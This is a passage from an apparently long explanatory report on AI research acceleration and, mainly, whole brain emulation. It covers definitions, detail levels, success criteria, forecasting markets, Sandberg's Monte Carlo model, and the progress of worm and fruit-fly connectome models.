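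Outsiders can't resolve this by checking METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that the material could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

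The most direct evidence against an imminent superhuman AI researcher concerns judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for one task in METR's November update, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of requests to write code for running and serving models. Its researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions came from pre-training, where staff had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure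 how long that would last.

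## Whole brain emulation: what would count and when it is expected

The milestones so far compare a machine with groups of people, such as undergraduates, graduate students or the staff of an AI company, while whole brain emulation (WBE) compares it with one particular brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought this gave the field a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Their report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use its definitions.

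### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces how the system does it, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let $x_t$ be the state of the brain at time $t$, $I_t$ its input and $O_t$ its output:

$$x_{t+1} = f(I_t, x_t), \qquad O_t = g(x_t).$$

A computer simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its states also correspond one-to-one with the brain's and change by the same rule.

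Even a good emulation would soon diverge from the original brain, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, making tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this divergence as long as the emulation behaves in ways the original brain might have.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report that it couldn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

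A good definition of WBE therefore has to exclude a good imitator, which is difficult because outsiders mostly see outputs. The terms are also used inconsistently. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. But the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes him as saying that "in a sense" they are. A forecasting question that uses "emulation" or "simulation" has to define the word.

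### Scanning, reconstructing and running a brain

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

A scan of dead tissue is enough only if what matters about a person is stored in the brain's structure. *Structural brain preservation* offers some evidence that it is. In one kind of surgery, doctors cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memories probably depend on ongoing activity, so an emulation might not remember the person's last few minutes.

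Reconstruction turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and identifies cell types. It then has to estimate each synapse's strength and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines these properties, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to record the brain's activity before scanning it. They describe inferring function from structure alone as an unsolved problem.

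A computer runs the model by updating every part from moment to moment, sending the resulting signals to a simulated or robotic body, and feeding sensations back to the model. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that nobody needs to understand how the whole brain produces thought, provided the parts and their local rules are right.

Researchers are much further along in running a model than in the other two steps. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells have been fully checked. Yet in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). According to Schons, it ran at 1/120th of real speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse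 MRI scan, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. The Fudan model meets this threshold, although its wiring is largely guesswork. A model could also meet it while lacking half the cerebral cortex, because the cortex has only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons.

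### How much detail the model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which one might model a brain. The table gives their estimates of what emulating a human brain in real time would require at each level. The last column shows when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Storage in terabytes | Year |
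|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modules | Mental functions, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections among 100,000 regions | Unknown | 0.00003 | – |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Every neuron, its connections and its firing | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
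| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^{6}$ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | $10^{26}$ | $10^{7}$ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of joined proteins | $10^{27}$ | $10^{8}$ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9. Their distribution | Also where the complexes are in the cell | $10^{30}$ | $10^{9}$ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | 2111 or 2201 |
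| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown | – |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4, which delays the expected date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

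The 2019 date for level 4 at a price of $1 million has already proved wrong. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would now take about 20,000 GPUs, which cost far more than that.

The list also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer copies its logic and ignores the electrons, because the logic doesn't depend on what individual electrons do. WBE requires a similar scale in the brain, below which a simple summary can replace the details. If there isn't one, they accept that WBE is infeasible.

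Daniel Eth, who has published on WBE, has become more pessimistic about this problem. In comments on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, he argues that because neurons evolved rather than being designed, they probably affect one another through many "side channels". Researchers would have to find all the important ones and check that the model reproduced them.

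### How much success counts as success

The roadmap's other ladder concerns what the finished product achieves.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, and how they interact |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into a description of one brain |
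| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of normal brain activity, such as sleeping or waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a. Social role | Doing a human job or, at the limit, fooling people who knew the original |
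| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity | Being a continuation of the original person |

If a laboratory scanned the brain of a violinist who had died, its first model might show the electrical rhythms of sleep and waking but not react to speech. That model would meet criterion 3 but fail 4. An improved model might learn to talk, make friends and get bored, but not know of the violinist's daughter or be able to play a note. It would meet criterion 4 but fail 5. A third model might remember most of her life and know how to play, but it could still fail 6a if it ran at 1/120th of normal speed, because it would be too slow to play in an orchestra. Two philosophers who agreed about everything this model did might still disagree about whether it met 6b and 6c.

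Schons expects the first human emulations to resemble the second model, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Newspapers could then correctly report that scientists had emulated a human brain, though nobody would have been uploaded.

The criteria don't form a clear order near the top. A language model can already do parts of some human jobs, which is progress towards 6a, without meeting criterion 3 at all. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it isn't obvious how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another or to the lower criteria.

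### What the forecasting questions require

In October 2025, the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a community median of November 2073. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen before January 2042 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 2207. The median was unchanged in November 2025.

Copies of the page from both months show no resolution criteria, and none turned up elsewhere. "Successfully emulated in full" could refer to criterion 3, 4 or 5. Two forecasters who expected a generic emulation in 2050 and a faithful copy of a person in 2100 could therefore give answers 50 years apart. In a companion question, 41 forecasters expected an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,620. Few employers would pay that, so the forecasters seem to have a laboratory demonstration in mind.

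Forecasters think other kinds of AI will reach human level before brain emulation does. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters collectively gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The question's criteria appear in a copy called *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. They require a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human, based on direct simulation of the connectome (the map of the brain's neurons and their connections). This must happen before any other digital entity equals or surpasses people at most or all core cognitive abilities.

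This wording handles imitators well. An AI that merely copied a person wouldn't count as an emulation, and a capable enough one would count as the rival and resolve the question No. The adjectives are less helpful, because "lasting" could mean a day or a decade, and a perfectly accurate emulation of someone with severe psychosis might not count because it wouldn't be sane.

If neither kind of machine exists before 2060, the question resolves as Ambiguous and forecasts on it don't count. Until an edit in October 2018, it would have resolved No. For a forecaster who thought there was a 2 percent chance that emulation would come first by 2060, a 48 percent chance that other AI would, and a 50 percent chance of neither, the edit raised the best forecast from 2 percent to 4 percent.

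Forecasters on a Metaculus question written by will_aldred (2024) gave a 1 percent chance that human mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasts on the date question. In October 2025 the median forecast for general AI was June 2033, so forecasters apparently saw almost no chance of uploading by mid-2038 but a 25 percent chance of emulation before 2042. Some of the gap may be because different people answered the two questions, and because a generic emulation wouldn't be an uploaded person.

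Manifold's markets define success more exactly but have very few traders. Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* requires all of the following before 2040, and its 10 traders put the chance at 10 percent:

- a scan of at least 90 percent of the brain's synapses, neurons and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells)
- ten autobiographical memories that independent sources have verified
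- a panel of at least three experts who find the personality consistent with the original's
- scores on mental tests within 5 percent of the person's earlier results
- validation by two separate organisations

Manifold's *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* relies instead on a published statement with ten signatories, each with a doctorate or equivalent and a research position. Its 15 traders gave a 74 percent chance that this standard would be met before 2075. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, but ten signatures would still be easy to get, because a successful project would probably employ more than ten qualified researchers and the criteria allow its own staff to sign.

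Manifold's *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* is much stricter, requiring more than 75 percent of philosophers of mind to agree that the upload preserves psychological continuity and identity. One trader objected that philosophers rely on intuition and "can't even agree that dualism is false". The market's probability was 80 percent with 19 traders, which looks far too high given philosophers' current views on uploading.

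The market Eth commented on, which stood at 38 percent with seven traders, shows how unreliable such prices can be. Eth put the chance of emulation coming first, and by 2053, at about 1 percent, and the chance of no other AGI by then at about 40 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 2.5 percent chance of emulation by 2053 if no other AGI arrives by then. If AI fails to reach human level by 2053, the likely reasons include slower progress in computing and science, which would delay emulation too.

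### Telling an emulation from an imitator

Suppose a company has trained an AI on every message, photograph and recording a person left behind. How would it do on the tests proposed in these questions?

This AI would probably do well on everyday behaviour. In Jones and Bergen's short conversations, judges already picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human more often than they picked real strangers, and this AI would have a lifetime of material to work from. The 5 percent rule in the 2040 market wouldn't stop it, because an imitator that knew the person's earlier test results could aim for them. A true emulation might fail, since people's own scores on mental tests can vary by more than 5 percent from day to day.

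Unfamiliar situations are a better test, because the imitator has no record to copy. But the scan destroys the original, so nobody can find out what the person would have done. Researchers could instead give the person unusual tasks before the scan and keep the results secret. Manifold has a version of this test for animals, in which the emulation must show behaviour that the animal learned before the scan.

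The same precaution would make the test of private memories workable. The 2040 market requires memories that independent sources can verify, so other people know about them and the imitator may have read about them. The market with ten signatories mentions memories known only to the person, but nobody can check those unless the person wrote them down first. A few months before the scan, the person could memorise 20 randomly chosen facts, each with ten equally likely answers, and seal the list. An imitator that guessed would have less than one chance in 100,000 of getting at least half right.

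A pass would show that the information came from the brain, but not that the machine was an emulation, because somebody might have decoded the memories from the scan and given them to the imitator. This is plausible, since in *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, the median estimate of the chance that memories could be extracted from a preserved brain was 40 percent.

Recognition by relatives is the weakest test. Relatives know the person well, but the imitator has read the family's messages, and the relatives may badly want to believe it is the person they knew. They might also reject a real emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, so the real one might seem clumsy and strange next to a polished imitator. At the very least, relatives would have to talk to both the emulation and the imitator without knowing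 which was which.

Requiring a match to recorded brain activity would rule out an AI trained on a person's diary, because it has no neurons to compare with the person's. But someone could still train a network to predict the recordings without reproducing what caused them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often can't determine a model's settings, and recommend also stimulating neurons and measuring the response. Researchers could keep some of these measurements secret, then stimulate the same neurons in the model and compare the responses. In a living person, they could do this only on a tiny scale. Doctors record from single human neurons only in clinical settings, and one implanted device typically picks up at most about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

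Inspectors could also look at how the machine was built. The definition in Manifold's *If human brain emulations are created* combines an adversarial Turing test with a requirement that the machine's thinking come entirely from structures like those of a human brain, down to the neuron. This audit excludes imitators, even one that has the decoded memories, but it can't show that the emulation works. A convincing claim would need the audit, the sealed memories and at least some of the stimulation tests.

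### Consciousness and survival

An emulation could pass all these tests without settling whether it meets criteria 6b and 6c. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of, so an accurate enough emulation would be conscious. Others think the material or the physical causes matter. *Biostasis* describes the view that first-person experience needs the same causal interactions between components as in a biological brain. On this view, an emulation run as software on an ordinary computer might have no experience, and brain-like chips might be needed instead.

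Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that apparent success with WBE would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Critics can reply that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an accurate emulation of someone who said she was conscious would say so too, whether or not it was conscious.

Personal identity is a separate question, since a conscious copy might still be somebody else. On psychological theories, a person survives wherever their memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way, so an upload could be the same person. On biological theories, a person is a living organism and dies when the organism does. Copies are a problem for psychological theories because, if a laboratory runs two emulations of the violinist, each has an equal claim to be her, but they can't both be numerically the same person as her. The philosopher Derek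 Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters, and that psychological continuity is worth caring about even when it branches.

*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) describes a dying patient who can either have their mind uploaded to a computer that controls a new body or undergo a dangerous brain transplant. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain should accept the surgical risk, while someone who thinks memories and character are enough might prefer the upload.

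PhilPapers' *Survey questions* (2020) includes the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A little over half of the philosophers who responded chose or leaned towards death, and just over a quarter chose or leaned towards survival. Even if the technology worked perfectly, support for survival would have to nearly triple for the 2100 market to resolve Yes. Philosophers might change their minds after meeting emulations, but nothing an emulation did would force them to.

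### Sandberg's model of the date

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) turned the roadmap into a probability distribution over dates. In each of 100,000 scenarios, the model picked a random value for each unknown and calculated the resulting date.

Each scenario begins with the level of detail that a brain requires, usually close to level 5. This sets the processing power needed, $C$. The computing budget, $B$, is between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely. The model then draws a curve $M(t)$ for the processing power that a dollar will buy in year $t$, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of past data. The hardware is ready in the first year when

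$$M(t) \times B \geq C.$$

Serious work on brain-scale scanning starts at a random time in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning usually succeeds about a decade later, with a standard deviation of ten years. Learning to turn scans into working models starts at the same time but is much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}}, T_{\text{scanning}}, T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

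For example, suppose a scenario needs level 5 on a budget of $100 million, and computers reach the required $10^{14}$ operations per second per dollar in 2058. Research starts in 2030, scanning works by 2042, and the neuroscience is ready by 2051. The emulation then arrives in 2058, because hardware is the last requirement to be met. A budget of $1 billion would bring the hardware forward by the time computers take to become ten times cheaper, about four to six years on the roadmap's trends.

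Sandberg also tried a different set of past data and a plain exponential curve.

| Data and curve for computer prices | Scenarios that never succeed | Median date among the rest | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, S-shaped | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Older data, S-shaped | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Main data, exponential | – | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

The dates leave out every scenario in which computers stop improving before they are good enough, so they are misleading in the same way as the LEAP panel's 2050. Although the older data give a median five years earlier, just over half of their scenarios never reach emulation, so the overall chance never reaches 50 percent. In the main version, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2072, when 62.5 percent of the successful scenarios have reached emulation. That is close to the Metaculus median of 2073, which may be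 a coincidence. Sandberg warns against treating the failure rates as serious estimates, since they follow from guesses about neuroscience and computing.

The median depends heavily on the curve he assumes for computer prices. Replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential delays it by 51 years, even though an exponential never levels off, because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend while the S-shaped curves reflect the faster progress after 2000.

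Sandberg didn't vary the assumptions about neuroscience, which may matter more. In every scenario, he assumed that a scan can be turned into a working model and that somebody eventually finds out how. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56 percent of the main scenarios and neuroscience in 35 percent, but with the older data neuroscience was last in 51 percent. Schons thinks the central problem today is getting the biological data to set the models' parameters. If Schons is right, hardware dominates Sandberg's results mainly because of how Sandberg set up the model.

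Sandberg also left out the cost of scanning. Schons extrapolates that the first map of a human brain's wiring would cost about $100 billion with current equipment, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. He expects costs to fall, and his optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. His margin of error is 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten the timeline much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and their speed depends on chemistry.

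The neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* gave even odds that a human would be emulated from a preserved brain by 2125, more than 70 years after Schons's date. Part of the gap is probably because Schons is forecasting a generic emulation, while an emulation from a preserved brain would be of a specific person.

How much warning forecasters would get also depends on which technology arrives last. If it is hardware, researchers will be able to emulate smaller brains years before they can afford to emulate a human one. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come after decades of little apparent progress, when computers may already be cheap enough to run thousands of human emulations.

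## Worm and fly brains: measuring partial emulation

If emulation is getting closer, the first signs should come from small animals, whose brains researchers can already map and simulate on ordinary computers. Results have been discouraging for the simplest candidate, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, but forty years later researchers still have no generally accepted emulation of the worm.

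Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map took 15 years to make. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The biologists pieced it together from five animals, so it doesn't describe any individual worm. Other teams have since mapped about ten individuals and found that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

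### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Like a scan of a human brain, the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each signal is or how the receiving neuron responds. To measure these directly, a researcher has to cut the worm open and record from one cell at a time, so data exist for only a few cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, filled many of the gaps with values from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons don't react to anything the body touches.

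The diagram also leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect distant neurons. In 2023 one team used light to switch on neurons and recorded how others in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some travelled outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

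Plasticity, the way connections change with experience, is missing too. A worm can learn to approach a smell it has encountered alongside food, but a map of its connections made on one day can't show how they would change the next.

BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses chemicals around it and moves in realistic zigzags. Its builders didn't know the strengths of the synapses, so they had a computer adjust them until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is therefore partly a result of the fitting, and a different set of strengths might have matched the recordings just as well. The builders checked only five of the individual neurons against electrical measurements.

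Another 2024 project trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because they would predict the activity without reproducing its causes.

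More recordings would help both approaches, but the best ones cover only about half the worm's neurons. Schons blames the worm's movement. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. He argues that critics make too much of the lack of a worm emulation, since some larger animals are easier to record. He is right about recording, but the worm is still good evidence that a complete wiring diagram alone isn't enough.

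### A fly model with one adjustable number

The fruit fly offers better evidence of progress. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from FlyWire, a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in one female fly's brain. They included about 127,400 of them. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge they produce, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. The effect of neuron $i$ on neuron $j$ is

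$$w_{ij} = s_i \, n_{ij} \, W.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $i$ to $j$, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if neuron $i$ excites other neurons and $-1$ if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They fitted only $W$, a single number for the whole brain, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

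The researchers then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond when they stimulated neurons for taste and for touch on the antennae, and which neurons feeding or grooming depended on. They checked these predictions against recordings from real flies and experiments that silenced or activated the same neurons. The model was right on 91 percent of 164 predictions. It also revealed that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

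This is strong evidence that wiring determines much of what these two circuits do, because a model with only one adjustable number is hard to tune to match the test results. The percentage is harder to interpret. If, for example, 80 percent of the tests had the answer "no effect", a model that always predicted no effect would score 80 percent. The team also chose circuits that biologists already understood well, so we can infer little from the score about the rest of the brain.

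Most of that brain is silent in the model. The model's neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real ones also fire on their own, and the model has no gap junctions or learning. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody has yet built a fly model in which the whole brain is active at its natural resting level. Shiu is one of the co-authors, so their account of his model isn't independent.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

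In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and searched for food. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon combined the FlyWire map and the 2024 model with NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body built by other researchers. Sensory signals enter the model, activity spreads through 139,255 simulated neurons, and the output moves the body.

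Eon claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy". The 2024 model had the same score, so the figure may have been carried over, although Nexithon Technologies gives 95 percent for the earlier model. If it was carried over, it measures predictions about feeding and grooming in a model that had no body, and does not measure how well the virtual fly walks. Nexithon says the figure covers a handful of observable behaviours. On either reading, it doesn't mean that the virtual fly does 91 percent of what a fly does.

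Eon's engineers also had to design the link between brain and body, because FlyWire maps only the brain, and the motor neurons for a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The engineers inferred which brain activity meant that the fly intended to move and connected it to movements of the virtual body. The map can't have supplied the leg coordination that a nerve cord provides, so other software must have done at least part of that work, though we can't tell how much from a video of the fly walking.

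Lifelike movement also doesn't require a map of a brain. In 2025 another team trained an ordinary neural network to control a virtual fly by imitating real flies and by trial and error. The virtual fly walked, flew, made rapid turns and found its way through winding trenches. Someone comparing videos of the two flies couldn't reliably tell which one used a real fly's wiring.

Neuroscientists' criticisms of the 2024 model also apply to Eon's fly, as far as it relies on that model. Schons points out that the modellers silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and that the model couldn't fly, socialise, learn or sing. He compares this stage of research to modelling how a bird flaps its wings in a constant wind with no obstacles. Nexithon is much more enthusiastic and concludes from Eon's result that wiring matters more than the details of individual neurons. The 164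 predictions support this for two circuits, but the virtual fly adds little because its builders supplied part of the behaviour.

### The male fly map and the video games

On September 3, 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus and other collaborators. A version of the data had been public for about a year. The map includes about 166,700 neurons, roughly 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. A future virtual fly could therefore send signals along mapped pathways to the motor neurons, though its builders would still have to model the muscles.

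The number of connections is less certain. Nexithon gives 124.2 million, more than twice the 50 million or so in FlyWire, although the male map has only a fifth more neurons. The two projects probably counted by different rules. Nexithon also reports that 40.1 percent of connections have proofread neurons (ones that people have checked for tracing errors) at both ends. The 124.2 million could be the total, in which case about 50 million connections meet that standard, or it could be the number that meet it, in which case the total is about 310 million. This ambiguity affects comparisons between maps and estimates of how much computing a model needs.

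Within days of the announcement, hobbyists were running the map in Minecraft, Doom and Super Mario 64. Nexithon calls this a stress test of the data, and it does show that people outside the project can download and use the map. But it isn't evidence of emulation, because the hobbyists choose which neurons receive the screen image and which control the buttons, and almost any active network connected to the controls would make the character do something. There is also no record of real flies playing these games to compare with the result.

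A simple control would be to shuffle the connections, keeping the number per neuron unchanged, and run the game again. If the character does just as well, the fly's particular wiring contributed nothing to its performance. Eon could run the same control on its virtual fly.

### Recording, wiring and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues measure progress in three areas: how much brain activity researchers can record, how much wiring they have mapped, and how realistic their models are. The table gives approximate figures from their report.

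| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Example of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 150 | About ten individuals | 136 neurons and a body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 80,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | A circuit of 3,000 neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Whole brain | 127,400 neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | 0.2% of the brain | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
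| Human | 86 billion | Hundreds | Less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion neurons, with wiring largely guessed |

The recording column overstates how completely the zebrafish brain has been recorded because it leaves out speed. Neurons can fire many times a second, and a microscope that takes one picture a second misses most of that activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second, counting at most 200 measurements. Recording every neuron in the larva's brain at that rate would score 20 million. One team recorded 70,000 neurons about once a second, which is 0.35 percent of the maximum. Another recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second and reached at least a quarter of the maximum, but so far in a single fish. For the mouse, a million neurons measured twice a second is about 0.014 percent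 of the mouse's maximum.

This measure is better than a count of neurons, but it leaves out the length of the recording. It also scores worm recordings too low, since most worm neurons send gradually varying signals and may not need to be measured 200 times a second.

The report has seven scales for models, running from pure simulation to full emulation: accuracy of the wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail of each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it meets a minimum standard. The 2024 fly model does very well on wiring and narrowly meets their requirement that a "whole brain" include 90 percent of neurons, but it is at the bottom of the plasticity scale. In a separate rating of existing models on ten features, none scored highly on all ten.

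A model could meet the minimum standard and still behave nothing like the animal. The report treats accuracy separately and says the field has no standard tests for it. It recommends checking models against recordings their builders didn't use, against the effects of stimulating particular neurons, and against behaviour in a body.

Mapping costs are easier to track. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Schons estimates that the price would have to fall to $10 per neuron to map a whole mouse brain for $1 billion, and to one cent per neuron to map a human brain for the same amount. Proofreading has been the main expense. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse map by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that Schons says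 cuts this work by a factor of about 80, which would reduce the cost to between $90 million and $260 million.

Those figures cover only the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, estimates that a full emulation project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with under a million neurons, at least $1 billion for a mouse, and at least $10 billion for a human. Extrapolating the falling price of wiring maps therefore predicts only when the maps will be affordable, which could be long before anyone can turn one into a working emulation.

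Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same range in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report, so the two estimates aren't independent. The estimate is based on conversations with experts and trends in technology, and it assumes that someone will fund the work.

### Ranking emulations by what was measured

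A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the scale ranks a model by how much biological information constrains its neurons and connections, regardless of how many neurons it has. The ranking depends on how detailed and complete the measurements are, and on whether researchers can keep updating them.

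This reverses the usual ranking. Fudan University's human model has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly models, but most of its wiring is guesswork. The fly models use the wiring of a real fly's brain, which software traced from images and people then corrected. Simulating 86 billion neurons is therefore better evidence of the computer's capacity than of progress towards emulation.

The review is mainly about digital twins, models of a living person that change as the person does. The scale's emphasis on updating is therefore less suitable for whole brain emulation, where the scan destroys the brain and leaves nothing to measure. Someone copying a brain at one moment could ignore that part of the scale. Electron microscopy can't be used on a living person, so human twins will probably combine detailed maps of small samples with statistics and whole-brain scans, according to the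 review. The Brighter Side of News reports that the review classes today's systems as partial counterparts of the brains they represent.

A more basic limit is that the scale assesses what goes into a model, not whether the model works. Researchers have had nearly complete wiring data for the worm for decades, but they haven't produced an emulation.

### Bringing back a learned behaviour

Manifold's market on uploading an animal tests the result instead. Researchers must first train an animal to behave measurably differently from others of its kind. They then scan its brain, which the scan may destroy, and simulate it on a computer. The market resolves Yes if the simulated brain shows the learned behaviour and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result. Any trainable animal qualifies, including a worm.

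Suppose a laboratory trains one fly to avoid the smell of banana and another to avoid the smell of vinegar, then scans each brain and simulates it. A simulation passes if it shows which smell its fly learned to avoid. Both flies walk and groom in the same way, so a lifelike virtual body can't distinguish them, and neither can a generic model that combines data from many flies or a controller trained to imitate normal movement. The researchers have to use the scan to recover something that the individual fly learned and include it in the simulation.

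The test therefore bears directly on the problem that has held back worm emulation. If training changes a synapse's strength without changing its visible structure, even a complete wiring map will miss the memory. A pass would show that, at least for that memory, the scan captured enough detail and the model interpreted it correctly.

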